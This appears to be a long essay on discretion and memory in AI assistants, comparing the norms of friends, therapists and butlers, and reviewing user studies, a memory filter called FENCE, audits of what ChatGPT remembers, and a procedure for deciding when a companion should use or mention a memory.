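Much of this concerns timing, so it is a better guide to raising a subject than most rules about confidentiality. But Negroponte's butler is discreet only on its owner's behalf. It may tell callers a white lie, and it gives people it knows a considerable advantage over strangers. Negroponte thought this advantage was "just fine", but it could be unfair to a stranger with an urgent reason to call.

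The computer scientist Mark Weiser had already objected to the metaphor in *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* (1992), a talk he gave while head of the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC. He argued that the metaphor carried over ideas of hierarchy and command, and warned against the appeal of "the perfect, all-powerful, slave". Weiser wanted computers to fade into the background, as electric motors had. But he conceded that a good butler is also invisible, and that people want a personal butler as well as a better life.

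Weiser preferred to spread partial information about a person across places, times and situations, rather than have one butler-like agent hold all of it. A system built like this would need less discretion, because the part that helped with a toast might have no record of the miscarriage. For the same reason, it would be less able to avoid hurting her by accident.

Weiser's worry about hierarchy leads to a more political objection, that servants' discretion mainly protected their employers. Staff might see an employer hit his wife or cheat the cook of her wages, but a servant who spoke about it risked losing his job and the reference he needed for the next one. In Berstler's terms, he had no acceptable way to end the silence, even when it harmed him.

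Some of this attitude survives in the profession. When a Hollywood butler took a dispute with an employer to the press and the courts, Steven Ferry complained in *Message from the Chairman* (2012), written for the International Institute of Modern Butlers, that such cases make butlers lose face. He advised butlers whose employers did not pay as promised to settle the matter privately or find another job. That may be sensible career advice, but it also means that the employer's next butler will not know what happened to the last one.

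The International Institute of Modern Butlers does set limits to loyalty. Its code requires butlers to obey the law, and it advises them to decide moral dilemmas generally by the welfare of society and the profession. This would support a butler who reported violence. The advice is less helpful when the interests of society and the profession differ, as they can when exposing wrongdoing would cause a scandal that embarrasses butlers as well as employers.

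Negroponte worried about the opposite problem, that an agent might reveal too much. In a 1994 essay for *Wired* (also recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database), he noted that enough butlers and maids had testified against former employers to show how much trusted agents know. He thought people were comfortable with an all-knowing agent in their pocket or television, and rightly less comfortable with one on the wider network, where it might become a "tattletale". His concern was the employer's exposure, but a court may need such testimony.

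The objection about power is strongest against silence towards outsiders, because such silence can hide a wrong from people who could stop it. It is much weaker against a butler's silence towards his employer, since nobody loses any protection when, for example, the butler serves breakfast late and does not mention the employer's dead son.

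## The argument that human norms of discretion apply to AI assistants

A friend, a therapist and a butler would each have some idea of what to do with the news of the miscarriage, though they would not all do the same thing. People who say that an AI assistant should behave as they would are usually relying on an argument with three premises:

1. Norms of discretion belong to roles because of what those roles do for people.
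2. An AI assistant does what some such role does.
3. The reasons for that role's norm do not depend on traits the assistant lacks.

If all three premises hold for a norm, it also applies to the assistant. The argument must be made separately for each norm, so a therapist's duty of confidentiality might apply to an assistant even if her habit of asking about your childhood does not.

### Why norms go with roles

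Support for the first premise comes from the relational norms model, which Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, extend from human relationships to AI. The model starts from the idea that people who deal with each other repeatedly face recurring problems of cooperation. Societies develop expectations about which of these problems each kind of relationship should solve. The model has four functions:

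- **Care** means helping someone because she needs it, without expecting a particular benefit in return.
- **Transaction** means exchanging benefits, with each side expecting a fair return.
- **Hierarchy** means coordinating people who have unequal authority, such as a director and an actor.
- **Mating** means finding and keeping a sexual or romantic partner.

Each kind of relationship combines these functions differently, and people may expect a function strongly, expect it weakly or object to it. Close friends should care for each other and usually avoid tracking who owes whom. Employers and employees exchange work for pay under unequal authority, and most people think their relationship should not be sexual. In one of the paper's examples, which involves discretion, a sexual remark that draws on intimate personal details may be welcome from a romantic partner but is objectionable from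 a boss.

In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier version of the model, which had reciprocity instead of transaction. They asked 423 Americans how much each of 20 common relationships should serve each function. A negative score meant that the relationship should not serve that function. The relationship between boss and employee averaged 85 for hierarchy, 8 for care and −92 for mating.

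The researchers then asked 1,320 other people to judge how wrong 12 everyday acts would be, such as seeing someone cry and walking away. Each person considered the acts in only one of ten relationships. The first group's expectations predicted the second group's judgements better than kinship, closeness or mutual dependence did. A statistical model using those expectations explained about 69% of the variation in average judgements, compared with 44% for each of the alternatives.

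Reciprocity was an exception, since people's expectations of it did not predict how harshly they judged failures to reciprocate. The researchers suspected that they had mixed up the strict exchange of favours between business partners with the looser mutual help of friends. All the participants were American, and other cultures may expect different things of a neighbour or a husband.

Norms of discretion have to follow from the four functions, since discretion is not one of them. This often works. Care explains why someone should remember a friend's miscarriage and be gentle about it. Transaction explains why a client who pays a lawyer can expect her not to profit from his secrets at his expense. Hierarchy explains why a question about pregnancy is more threatening from a boss than from a friend, because the boss can act on the answer.

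But the experiments show only that people judge conduct by what they think a relationship is for. Earp and Porsdam Mann state explicitly that their model describes norms people hold and does not show that those norms are good. Servants' silence about violence in the house, for instance, served its function very well for the employer.

Some norms may have no function to transfer. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define behaviour as normative if a community conventionally approves of it or disapproves of its absence. They add that what counts as appropriate is often arbitrary, and that people follow many conventions mainly because others did so before them. If a butler's quiet bow is just a custom, an assistant that does a butler's work has no reason to imitate it. The first premise is therefore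 safest for norms with identifiable benefits, such as medical confidentiality, which lets a patient describe her symptoms without worrying about who will hear of them.

### One assistant, several roles

The second premise is easy to accept for a program that does one job, but harder to apply to a general assistant. In one day, a man might ask the same assistant to test him on Spanish verbs, write to his landlord, and help him think about his mother's dementia. A good tutor brings up yesterday's mistakes. A good secretary uses what she knows about the landlord without remarking on it. A confidant might wait for him to mention his mother again. If he does badly on his verbs the next morning, a confidant might guess why and say nothing, while a tutor might ask whether something is wrong.

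In *The Code That Binds Us*, a 2024 conference paper, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues place human helpers on a scale from specialists to generalists, with a dental hygienist near one end and a chief executive's personal assistant near the other. They expect AI assistants to be mostly generalists, and warn that this makes it harder to decide which norms should govern them. For example, a young person learning to code may start confiding in the AI tutor because it seems able to respond.

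Earp and Porsdam Mann's paper shows that whether a reply is appropriate depends heavily on the assistant's role. A user tells a chatbot that she is lonely and depressed, and it replies that it can't discuss her personal life and that she should seek help elsewhere. This is a reasonable answer from a maths tutor, but a terrible one from an app that screens people for mental health problems. A general assistant could be doing either job when it receives the message.

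People also combine roles, as when a colleague is a friend. They can usually show which role they are in, such as by closing the office door or saying "I'm asking as a friend". A chat window looks the same whatever the user is talking about.

An assistant could follow the norms of the role in which the user first shared the information. This would respect what she expected when she spoke, but it would rule out welcome help, such as remembering her wheelchair when she plans a holiday. The assistant could instead follow the norms of the role she wants now, but then it would treat anything she confides late at night as ordinary office information the next morning. Following the strictest norm doesn't work either, because it is unclear which norm is stricter when a therapist ought to raise a subject and a butler ought not to.

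It seems better to use the two roles for different decisions. Who else may learn the fact should depend on the role in which she shared it, because she relied on that role when she spoke. The assistant should decide whether to bring the fact up with her based on her present request, which is the best evidence of what she wants to hear. Some cases are still difficult under this approach, but what she said in confidence stays confidential when the task changes.

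Current AI systems have probably learned enough about human roles to try to follow their norms. Leibo and colleagues point out that a developer can simply tell a language model to behave as a human janitor would. In their view, its failures look more like slipping out of the role than lacking information about how janitors behave. If so, confusion between roles is a bigger practical problem than ignorance of any one role.

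It is also doubtful whether an assistant does what a friend does. Earp and colleagues distinguish caring about someone from providing care. A nurse may feed a patient as part of her job whether or not she is fond of him. Earp and colleagues assume that present AI systems have no feelings, so an assistant can listen and advise but cannot be concerned for the user. They think assistants are more like paid carers, whose help nobody expects to be free or to come from love. On this view, the second premise fits therapists and butlers better than friends.

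### What the assistant lacks

Manzini and colleagues warn that some features of human relationships have no equivalent with an assistant, which weakens simple analogies. They still think human relationships are a useful starting point, because many of the risks arise from these differences. Six differences matter most for discretion.

People's memories fade, which makes them somewhat more discreet without any effort. A friend who can barely remember what you said in March is unlikely to quote it in June. An AI assistant can keep the exact words until someone deletes or replaces them. This difference strengthens the case for limiting what an assistant keeps and how often it mentions old matters, and it weakens the expectation that remembering shows affection. It doesn't change the duty not to tell other people, because a secret is confidential however well it is remembered.

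**An assistant's attention is not scarce.** According to Earp and colleagues, attention means something between people partly because each person has so little of it. A friend who remembers that a baby shower may be painful for you has thought about you when he could have been thinking about something else. An assistant can give the same attention to millions of users at once, so a sympathetic reminder from it means less as a gesture but can hurt just as much. An assistant that had the fact of the miscarriage in front of it also has less excuse than a busy secretary for overlooking it and adding a tactless joke. This strengthens the norm of taking care over a draft but doesn't affect the norm of confidentiality.

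**An AI assistant cannot be embarrassed.** People avoid painful subjects partly to spare themselves. An assistant lacks that reason, but it has as much reason as a person to spare the user. Embarrassment also warns people when they have gone too far, whereas an assistant has to work this out from what the user types. Two friends who know each other's secrets both have something to lose, but a user who confides in an assistant learns no secrets that would give her a similar hold over it. Her position is therefore more like a patient's, which strengthens the case for a professional's confidentiality.

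An AI assistant doesn't socialize with its user's friends and family, so ordinary gossip is less of a danger, at least until it can email them. But it also has no reputation among them to lose, and reputation helps keep people discreet. People who repeat secrets soon find that nobody confides in them, and Earp and colleagues note that AI companions face no such risk of ostracism. The norm against gossip still has a purpose, but it needs another means of enforcement, such as law or competition between providers.

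**It is doubtful that anyone can hold an AI assistant accountable.** Manzini and colleagues observe that users cannot punish an assistant with disappointment, anger or a loss of trust, as they could a person. Earp and colleagues add that present systems cannot recognise duties owed to another person, even if they can act as though they do. If discretion is a kind of justice between people, as Simmel thought, an assistant cannot strictly owe it, and someone else must, most plausibly the company that builds and runs the assistant. This weakens the case for letting an assistant decide for itself to break a confidence, since it may be unable to answer for that decision the way a therapist must after warning a possible victim. Users still have an interest in not being hurt or exposed, whoever is to blame.

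Earp and colleagues call human relationships with AI "layered" because there is usually a company behind the system. They compare this to a family with a nanny. Her relationship with the parents is transactional because they pay her, while her relationship with the child is mainly based on care and authority. An assistant's user is, oddly, in the position of both the parents who pay and the child who receives care. Parents would normally worry about how their child would cope if the nanny left, but a provider need not have the same concern for its users.

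A provider can also change an assistant's behavior overnight. After an update to Replika, an AI companion app, the companions stopped returning users' sexual advances, and some users were distressed. An update could just as suddenly change what an assistant mentions. The provider's involvement strengthens the norms against disclosure and exploitation, and makes it less accurate to say that a user has told "only" her assistant. It barely affects tact, because a clumsy reminder hurts the user no matter who else holds the data. A user who runs a model on her own computer can avoid most of the provider's involvement.

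The third premise therefore holds best for norms that protect the user from exposure, exploitation and hurt, since she can suffer these whatever the assistant is like. It holds least well for norms that depend on affection, such as the expectation that a friend will ask how you are.

### Whether people already treat computers socially

If people already apply social rules to computers, perhaps human norms apply to assistants whether or not the three premises hold. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the American researchers Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Youngme Moon, whose work from the 1990s on gave rise to the theory that "computers are social actors".

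In a 1994 experiment, Nass and his colleagues had students work with a computer that taught them facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Some students then rated its performance on the same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. People are usually kinder about someone's work when that person is the one asking, and the students treated the computer the same way. Their ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, though each group had only ten students.

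Reeves and Nass thought such reactions were automatic, because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially. They believed that experience with computers would make no difference. Nass and Moon later explained the behaviour as overlearning, in which people know a social rule so well that they follow it even where it serves no purpose. *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) cites Reeves and Nass as saying that people expect computers to be polite in return.

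Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 experiment with 132 people and found no difference between the two groups, which both averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to new machines and stop once they are used to them. If so, today's chatbots may lose the effect too. However, the participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared data. The program also avoided human touches and called itself "this computer", whereas modern assistants chat fluently and say "I". *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots because they are newer and give stronger social cues, but it did not repeat the experiment to test this expectation.

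Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues tested this more directly in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*. They asked 432 American adults to imagine the world ten years from now and say how partners in seven kinds of relationship should behave. In some versions both partners were human, and in others one was a superintelligent AI. Participants often endorsed norms of care and romance for human friends and partners but rejected them for AI ones. They also wanted people to keep at least equal authority, even when a human student had an AI teacher. But they applied some norms to both humans and AI, such as the one against romance between teacher and student.

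These answers concern an imagined machine far more capable than the people judging it, and the survey did not ask about discretion. But other research also suggests that people adjust human norms for AI without discarding them. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), participants who recognised an exercise partner as non-human valued its encouragement and reliability but did not expect it to reciprocate. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. Participants considered the same choice most appropriate for a person and a language model, but how acceptable they found the other choices depended on which was deciding. People might similarly agree on what a discreet assistant would do, but judge an indiscreet assistant more or less harshly than an indiscreet person.

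None of this settles what an assistant should do. An assistant's discretion about a user protects the user, who has feelings, whereas being polite to a computer to spare its feelings is pointless if it has none. Evidence that people are wrong to treat computers as people therefore does little to weaken the argument that human norms of discretion apply to assistants. The argument would still hold if every user knew she was talking to software and felt nothing for it.

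People's expectations do matter in another way. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) argues that the norms we should adopt depend partly on which ones people find intuitive, and on the benefits and drawbacks of maintaining them. One reason is that people act on their expectations. If a woman tells an assistant about her miscarriage because she assumes it will behave like a therapist, it lets her down by being indiscreet, even if her assumption was naive. A provider that encouraged the assumption would bear more of the blame.

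### New norms, or rules set by each user

Some researchers would rather not start from human roles. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, suggests developing theories of these relationships without using human ones as the reference point. It compares AI companions to email, which changed how quickly people expect colleagues to reply. New technologies produce new norms, and some that would suit assistants have no good human model. For example, it seems sensible for an assistant to show users a list of what it has concluded about them, though it would be alarming if a friend did this.

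Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, designed a procedure for AI companions. They interviewed 14 users and turned the findings into five checks for a companion to make before using a memory, and four ways to handle the memory. They tested the procedure on five language models in 80 scenarios, with two other models as judges. Both judges preferred the replies that followed the procedure, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The improvement was clear for three of the five models, but not for GPT or Claude. The scores also varied with the judge's model family, so the result is weaker evidence than the same preference among users would be.

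One problem with starting afresh is that users already bring human norms to AI. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes a "normative vacuum", in which people with AI companions have no settled conventions to rely on. Some of them wondered whether loyalty and exclusivity could apply to an AI partner. Despite the lack of settled conventions, one user was confused and upset when her companion broke her expectations of commitment during a role-played date. Another problem is that, until new conventions settle, providers are likely to write most of them, and they have their own interests.

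New norms would need reasons too, and most would be the same reasons that support human norms, such as protecting people from exposure. The two approaches may therefore lead to similar norms. Anyone who adapts human norms has to drop those that fail the third premise and add others to account for the assistant's perfect records and the involvement of a provider, while starting afresh requires explaining why a user should lose a protection she would have had with a person.

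The other alternative is to let each user decide, which is roughly what happens among friends. Leibo and colleagues argue that friends can change the norms between them through their own history, for instance by taking turns to pay for dinner, while norms between strangers change only through collective action. A user could tell an assistant never to mention her health unless she does, or to keep her work and private life apart. Earp and colleagues suggest letting users choose how many roles an assistant combines, and letting competent users authorise it in advance to overrule them, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. For example, a woman might ask an assistant to remind her about March if she ever agrees to organise a baby shower.

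Letting users write their own rules respects differences between people, which no general norm can do. But users must then predict what will hurt them. Few people who have just had a miscarriage will think to write a rule about toasts, and writing it would itself be a painful reminder. Manzini and colleagues make a similar point about consent, noting that users cannot foresee every use of a general assistant when they sign up. Friends can learn each other's rules from a wince or a change of subject, but an assistant that works through text misses most of these signs.

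An assistant needs defaults for how to behave before a user gives any instructions, and human norms are a good source of them. A user's instructions should override these defaults when only her own feelings are at stake. For example, if she wants the assistant to mention her miscarriage freely, therapists' customs about discretion are not a reason to refuse.

### The baby shower under three sets of norms

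The miscarriage case shows how much the choice of role matters. The table lists what a friend, a therapist and a butler would probably do with that information in June.

| What to do with the fact | Friend | Therapist | Butler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it until June | Yes, since forgetting would hurt her | Yes, for her treatment | Yes, to anticipate what she needs |
| Let it shape the toast silently | Yes, but doing only this would seem cold | Doubtful, since writing a toast is not therapy | Yes, as a matter of course |
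| Mention it to her | Perhaps, depending on how she has talked about it since | In a session, but not outside one | No |
| Mention it where colleagues can hear | No | No | No |
| Tell the host why she is leaving early | Only with her permission | Only with her consent | Only on her instructions |

The three agree about the colleagues and the host, so for those acts nobody needs to decide whether the assistant is more like a friend or a butler, and the problem of mixed roles hardly arises. They disagree about what to say to the woman herself, and the differences between people and assistants help to choose among them.

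A friend's kind word to a woman who had a miscarriage in March is the hardest example to apply to an AI assistant. It means something because he chose to think of her, and he has probably seen how she has coped since. The assistant may have heard about the miscarriage once and know nothing about the three months that followed.

A therapist could ask a client how she feels about giving a toast, because the client comes to a session to talk about herself and knows when it begins and ends. A user who asks an AI assistant to write a toast is more like a client who meets her therapist in a supermarket. If the user had written that she was dreading the party, she would have raised her feelings herself, and the therapist's practice of gently asking more would be a better guide for the assistant.

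The butler's norm fits the request best, since she asked for a piece of work, not a conversation about her life. But the user cannot see that the assistant left out a joke, whereas an employer can see that breakfast is late. The assistant could make up for this by offering two drafts, one brief and one more playful, with jokes about the colleague rather than about who will be next. That would give her the warm, silly toast she may have wanted without making her read about March.

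If she asked why neither draft included the usual joke, a butler might be excused for politely avoiding the question, but the assistant should tell her why.

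## Keeping and forgetting

A friend who hears about a miscarriage can't choose to forget it, so norms of discretion among people mostly cover what he asks, does or says afterwards. The designers of an AI assistant can decide in advance what it will remember, for how long, and what will make it forget. An assistant's discretion could therefore begin earlier than a person's, with the decision whether to keep any record of a conversation.

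Storing a fact can be a problem even if the assistant handles it well later. The user has to trust that it will, and anyone who gets into her account may be able to read the fact. Some people also object to the record itself. One user surveyed for *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) was troubled that something they had told an AI had become a lasting "digital file".

### How users compare an assistant's memory with a person's

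Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about its memory. The users thought it differed from human memory in four ways: it seemed permanent, detailed, accurate and free of emotion. These are impressions, and ChatGPT does forget some things and get others wrong.

The interviewees thought that both kinds of memory help to build a relationship, but most of them were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. They wanted to find, see and control these memories more easily.

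Mistaken ideas about how memory works may explain part of the surprise. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students and recent graduates. Several believed that an assistant's memory ended with the conversation, a belief that may lead users to say things they would never put in a lasting record. Others thought that the company trained the model on their words, which would then stay in it permanently. Users who believe this may see no point in deleting anything.

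### What people want an assistant to forget

Xu and colleagues asked American adults to describe times when they had told an AI something and later wanted it to forget. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people. Because they screened out anyone who had never wanted this, the survey can show what people have in mind but not how common the wish is.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories. Seven resemble those listed in privacy laws: identifying details, health, finances, legal and administrative proceedings, sex and the intimate body, ethnic and cultural background, and religious or political beliefs. Five have more to do with relationships and reputation: romantic relationships, family, tense relationships with friends or colleagues, career-sensitive information, and stigmatised activities. The other three are emotionally vulnerable disclosures, negative opinions of oneself,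 and traumatic or other adverse experiences. A miscarriage could fall under several of these categories.

A small detail can make a fact sensitive. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that she works in technology, but not that she is looking for another job while still employed.

Some people had said more than they meant to because they were upset, drunk or short of sleep. Others needed advice about a relationship, their sexual health or a legal problem, and could not get it without explaining the situation. Telling them to share less would not have helped much. They wanted the assistant to use the information that evening and then forget it.

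Providers differ on what an assistant should leave out of its memory. Xu and colleagues point out that Anthropic's list of sensitive topics Claude leaves out by default includes health but not emotional vulnerability, self-image or conflicts with other people. An assistant that followed such a list literally might leave out a woman's diagnosis of depression but save her belief that she is a bad mother.

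### A filter that keeps chosen subjects out of memory

Xu and colleagues also built a filter called FENCE, which works in three steps:

1. The user chooses which of the 15 categories to keep out of memory. All of them are switched on at the start.
2. A small language model checks each message against her choices.
3. If a message matches, the whole conversation stays out of memory, and the software deletes it after 24 hours. The user can extend this to a week, keep the conversation in her history without letting it into memory, or treat it as an ordinary chat.

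The assistant can still use everything she says within the conversation itself.

Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory system in a one-hour video session, using the same invented scenario for both. With the ordinary system, only three found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the AI to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One participant asked it to forget a phone number, then tested whether it still knew the number. When it claimed not to, the participant said, "I don't believe it." The number was still visible further up the chat.

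With FENCE, 12 of the 15 participants found it easier to understand what the system would remember and why. Participants also tended to trust it more and find it more usable, though it did not clearly reduce the mental effort of managing memory. Four people left all 15 categories switched on. Others were more selective. One let the assistant keep their professional background to avoid explaining it again, and another thought of some emotional disclosures as diary entries, which the AI should not refer to later.

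Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger protection did not make the system less useful to these participants. An hour is too short to establish that, because the harm from not keeping a fact appears weeks later, when the user needs the assistant to know it.

The filter also makes mistakes. On a test set of 1,300 messages, the small model found about 82% of the sensitive content that human judges had marked, and about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. The best of the four models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94%, with a similar share of wrong labels. Even a correct label can exclude something the user wants remembered. One participant gave the example of a novelist who wants the AI to remember a character's traumatic past, and also worried that a single private remark could exclude a chat containing months of other work.

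### What ChatGPT has kept

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, it wrote that it was steering the system away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user asked. On a help page about its yearly review feature, OpenAI also writes that it has trained ChatGPT not to do this. It once gave the same assurance on its main help page about memory, but now warns there that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. OpenAI's separate health service, ChatGPT Health, is meant to remember such information and, according to the company, has its own memory feature.

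Three audits can be used to compare these statements with what ChatGPT stored: Dash, Wu and colleagues' *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Zaman and Hoque's *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), and Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*. All three studied chat histories that people had downloaded from OpenAI and donated, and used language models to label the contents. Zaman and Hoque appear to have used the same donations as Garimella, but they grouped all the memories from one conversation into a single log.

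| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque | Garimella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where users lived | Mostly Europe and the United States | India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan | India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere |
| Memories examined | 2,050 entries from a group of 80 users | 7,051 logs from 766 users | 12,112 entries from 766 users |
| Saved without a detected request | 96% | 95% | 99.4% |
| Sensitive content | 28% personal data; 7% specially protected data, such as health or religion; 52% psychological information | 41% health-related on a broad definition, 18% on a narrower one | 0.7% "highly sensitive" |

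Users almost never asked ChatGPT to save what it saved, so OpenAI's software made nearly all the decisions about what to keep. Users might not have objected, since someone who mentions that she is vegetarian may be glad not to have to repeat it.

The psychological information that Dash and colleagues found was mostly about what people wanted, such as a man's strong desire to change his life. Other entries recorded that a user feared failure in career decisions, or felt lonely despite having friends and family. Such facts may not count as sensitive under data protection law, but they are similar to what respondents in Xu and colleagues' survey wanted forgotten.

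Some of the specially protected data seems to conflict with OpenAI's assurance. Seven per cent of the 2,050 entries is about 140, but users had made only 84 explicit requests on any subject. Even if every request had concerned protected data, about 60 of the 140 entries would have been saved without a request. This figure is rough because the human checkers agreed with the model's labels on personal and protected data only 74% of the time. OpenAI had also promised only to steer ChatGPT away from such facts, and one cannot tell how well it did so without knowing how many sensitive facts users typed in.

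Zaman and Hoque examined 179,057 conversations as well as ChatGPT's memories. They found health information in 21% of conversations and 41% of memory logs, but most of the logs they counted as health-related contained only something like the user's age, gender or job. The difference is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT singled out health facts to keep. The model that labeled the logs also gave 82% of all logs its lowest risk score, which was meant for text with no personal health information. The remaining 18% is slightly below the 21% found for conversations.

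The study's figures also allow a rough check on particular subjects. Symptoms were the main health disclosure in about 3.4% of conversations but only 1.8% of memory logs, so ChatGPT may have left many of them out. Stigmatised conditions, such as addiction and mental illness, accounted for just under 2% of both. If OpenAI's steering worked, it does not seem to have worked for the facts that could embarrass people most. High-risk material made up 3.6% of both conversations and memory logs, which does not support Zaman and Hoque's claim that memory kept a disproportionate amount of it.

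Their examples are more persuasive than that claim. ChatGPT had turned passing complaints into descriptions of a person. For instance, it recorded that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Another entry was about treatment for opioid addiction. A doctor's notes would normally show when the patient had the cough, and a later doctor would not assume she still had it.

Garimella's figures temper the more alarming ones. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. The exceptions included a student's database password and lists of psychiatric drugs with doses. More than a quarter of users had memories that identified other people, such as their children, former partners or colleagues. A friend would also remember what you told him about your ex-husband, but he would not usually keep it in a file without your ex-husband's knowledge.

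Users in Chen and colleagues' interviews thought ChatGPT's memory was accurate, and it largely was. Dash and colleagues used a language model to compare each memory with what the user had written. The model classified 77% of memories as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as poorly supported or unsupported, though some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files the model had no access to. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is a fair guess and would do little harm if it were wrong, but a wrong guess of the same kind about a user's health or marriage could do much more.

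These audits all cover ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they know, the data users can download no longer includes memory entries. Outsiders therefore cannot easily repeat the audits on the newer system, which draws on far more of what users say.

Users who don't trust a memory they can't inspect could try withholding the fact. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword questions before the user sends them, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for quitting strategies. More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. But the assistant then has less information, so someone who wants advice about her own situation may get general advice.

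### Whether an assistant should forget as people do

The best reason for an assistant to forget is that people change and old facts mislead. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, a reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered, and the picture included a wedding ring although the reporter was no longer married. ChatGPT may have used an old memory or guessed. A friend with a hazy memory of someone's marriage would probably ask before mentioning it, but an assistant with a clear, undated record has no reason to check.

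Forgetting also lets people leave parts of their past behind. Someone who recovered from an addiction years ago may not want an assistant to treat every question about a headache as coming from an addict.

OpenAI's alternative is to update old facts instead of dropping them. This works for a trip, which has an end date, but the assistant can't update a marriage that has ended unless it receives information about the divorce. A filter can make this problem worse by blocking that kind of information. If the woman in the baby-shower case had switched on a filter like FENCE in February, it would have kept out news of the miscarriage but left any earlier mention of her pregnancy in memory.

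One argument against forgetting is that people value continuity. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed liked not having to re-enter everything when working on a long assignment. Another thought it would be useful if an assistant remembered what a user had confided in it.

Forgetting can also be dangerous. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalization at OpenAI, told Axios that she had asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, but ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. Kaplan is promoting her own product, but her example shows how an old health record can be useful in a later conversation that nobody foresaw.

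Xu and colleagues accept that someone who wants health information kept out of memory may still want the assistant to remember an allergy. Human memory is a poor model here because people tend to forget what they hear once and never need, and a user may mention her nut allergy only once. People also remember shocking news well, so a friend may forget which nuts she can't eat long before he forgets her miscarriage. An assistant that copied him would remember the miscarriage, which she would rather it forgot, but lose the allergy information that keeps her safe.

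Human forgetting is also unpredictable, so people remind a host about an allergy before dinner. A user who believes her assistant never forgets may stop reminding it. If it has lost the record of her allergy without telling her, she is worse off than with an assistant that has no memory.

Designers would do better to copy the benefits of human forgetting than the way it happens, and to set different rules for different kinds of fact. An assistant could remember an allergy until the user deletes it. It could store a job or a marriage with the date the user mentioned it, and check that it is still current before relying on it. It could forget a cough or a bad night when the conversation ends, unless the user asks it to remember.

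The miscarriage does not fit neatly into any of these groups. The assistant could delete its record of the pregnancy in March and keep no record of why. In June it would not add a line about her own baby to the toast, and it could not bring up the miscarriage. But it would also have no reason to leave out the joke about who will be next.

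## Using a memory silently and mentioning it openly

Suppose the assistant has kept the news of the miscarriage after all. Each time the user writes, it has to decide whether the news should affect its reply and whether to mention it. Mentioning everything it remembers will sometimes hurt her, but if it never mentions its memories, she can't tell why it answers as it does.

### What companion users say about reminders

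The procedure that Guo and colleagues designed for AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, grew out of their interviews with 14 users. Six of the interviews covered companionship generally. The other eight were about times when a companion had remembered something, forgotten it, or brought it up unprompted. The researchers drew eight themes from those:

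1. Remembering can show care, and ignoring what a user has supplied can disappoint.
2. Carrying on naturally works better than announcing that one remembers.
3. A memory has to suit the present situation and mood.
4. A companion should leave closed subjects closed.
5. Users want control over what a companion keeps and, separately, over what it uses.
6. Memories have to change when the user's life does.
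7. One experience should not become a label for someone's personality.
8. A memory should be true, belong to the right person, and not come up too often.

One woman liked the idea of a companion asking whether the jasmine she had made last time was dry yet, because it followed up on something they had been doing together. She was less pleased when a companion asked if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke, two days after a low mood. Another user wanted an iced drink to cool down, but the companion warned against cold drinks because of an older preference. In one role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a fear of thunder it had remembered.

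These people had sought a relationship, unlike most users who want a toast. The participant whose situation was closest to the baby shower case also used chatbots for ordinary tasks. This person had deliberately started a new conversation and did not want an earlier personal problem carried over into it.

### Five checks before using a memory

The procedure, called Reconsider, is a set of written instructions for a model. Its five checks are:

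1. **Validity.** Is the memory about the right person, and does it still hold?
2. **Permission.** Does the user allow this use now? If she has asked the companion not to mention something, hints and metaphors break the rule too.
3. **Value.** Would the reply be worse without it? A similar topic or mood is not enough of a reason.
4. **Timing.** Is there a reason to use it at this moment?
5. **Scope.** Does the memory support what the model is about to conclude from it? One bad night does not make someone an insomniac.

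If a memory fails one check, doing well on another does not make up for it. The model then handles each memory in one of four ways, as the table shows for the toast.

| Way of handling | When it applies | At the baby shower |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | It fails a check or adds nothing | Write the toast as if the assistant knew nothing |
| Use it silently | It improves the reply, and the reply need not state it | Leave out the joke about who will be next |
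| Mention it | It is the answer, or the user expects to hear it | Explain the missing joke if she asks about it |
| Ask first | It would help, but permission is unclear | Ask whether there is anything to avoid |

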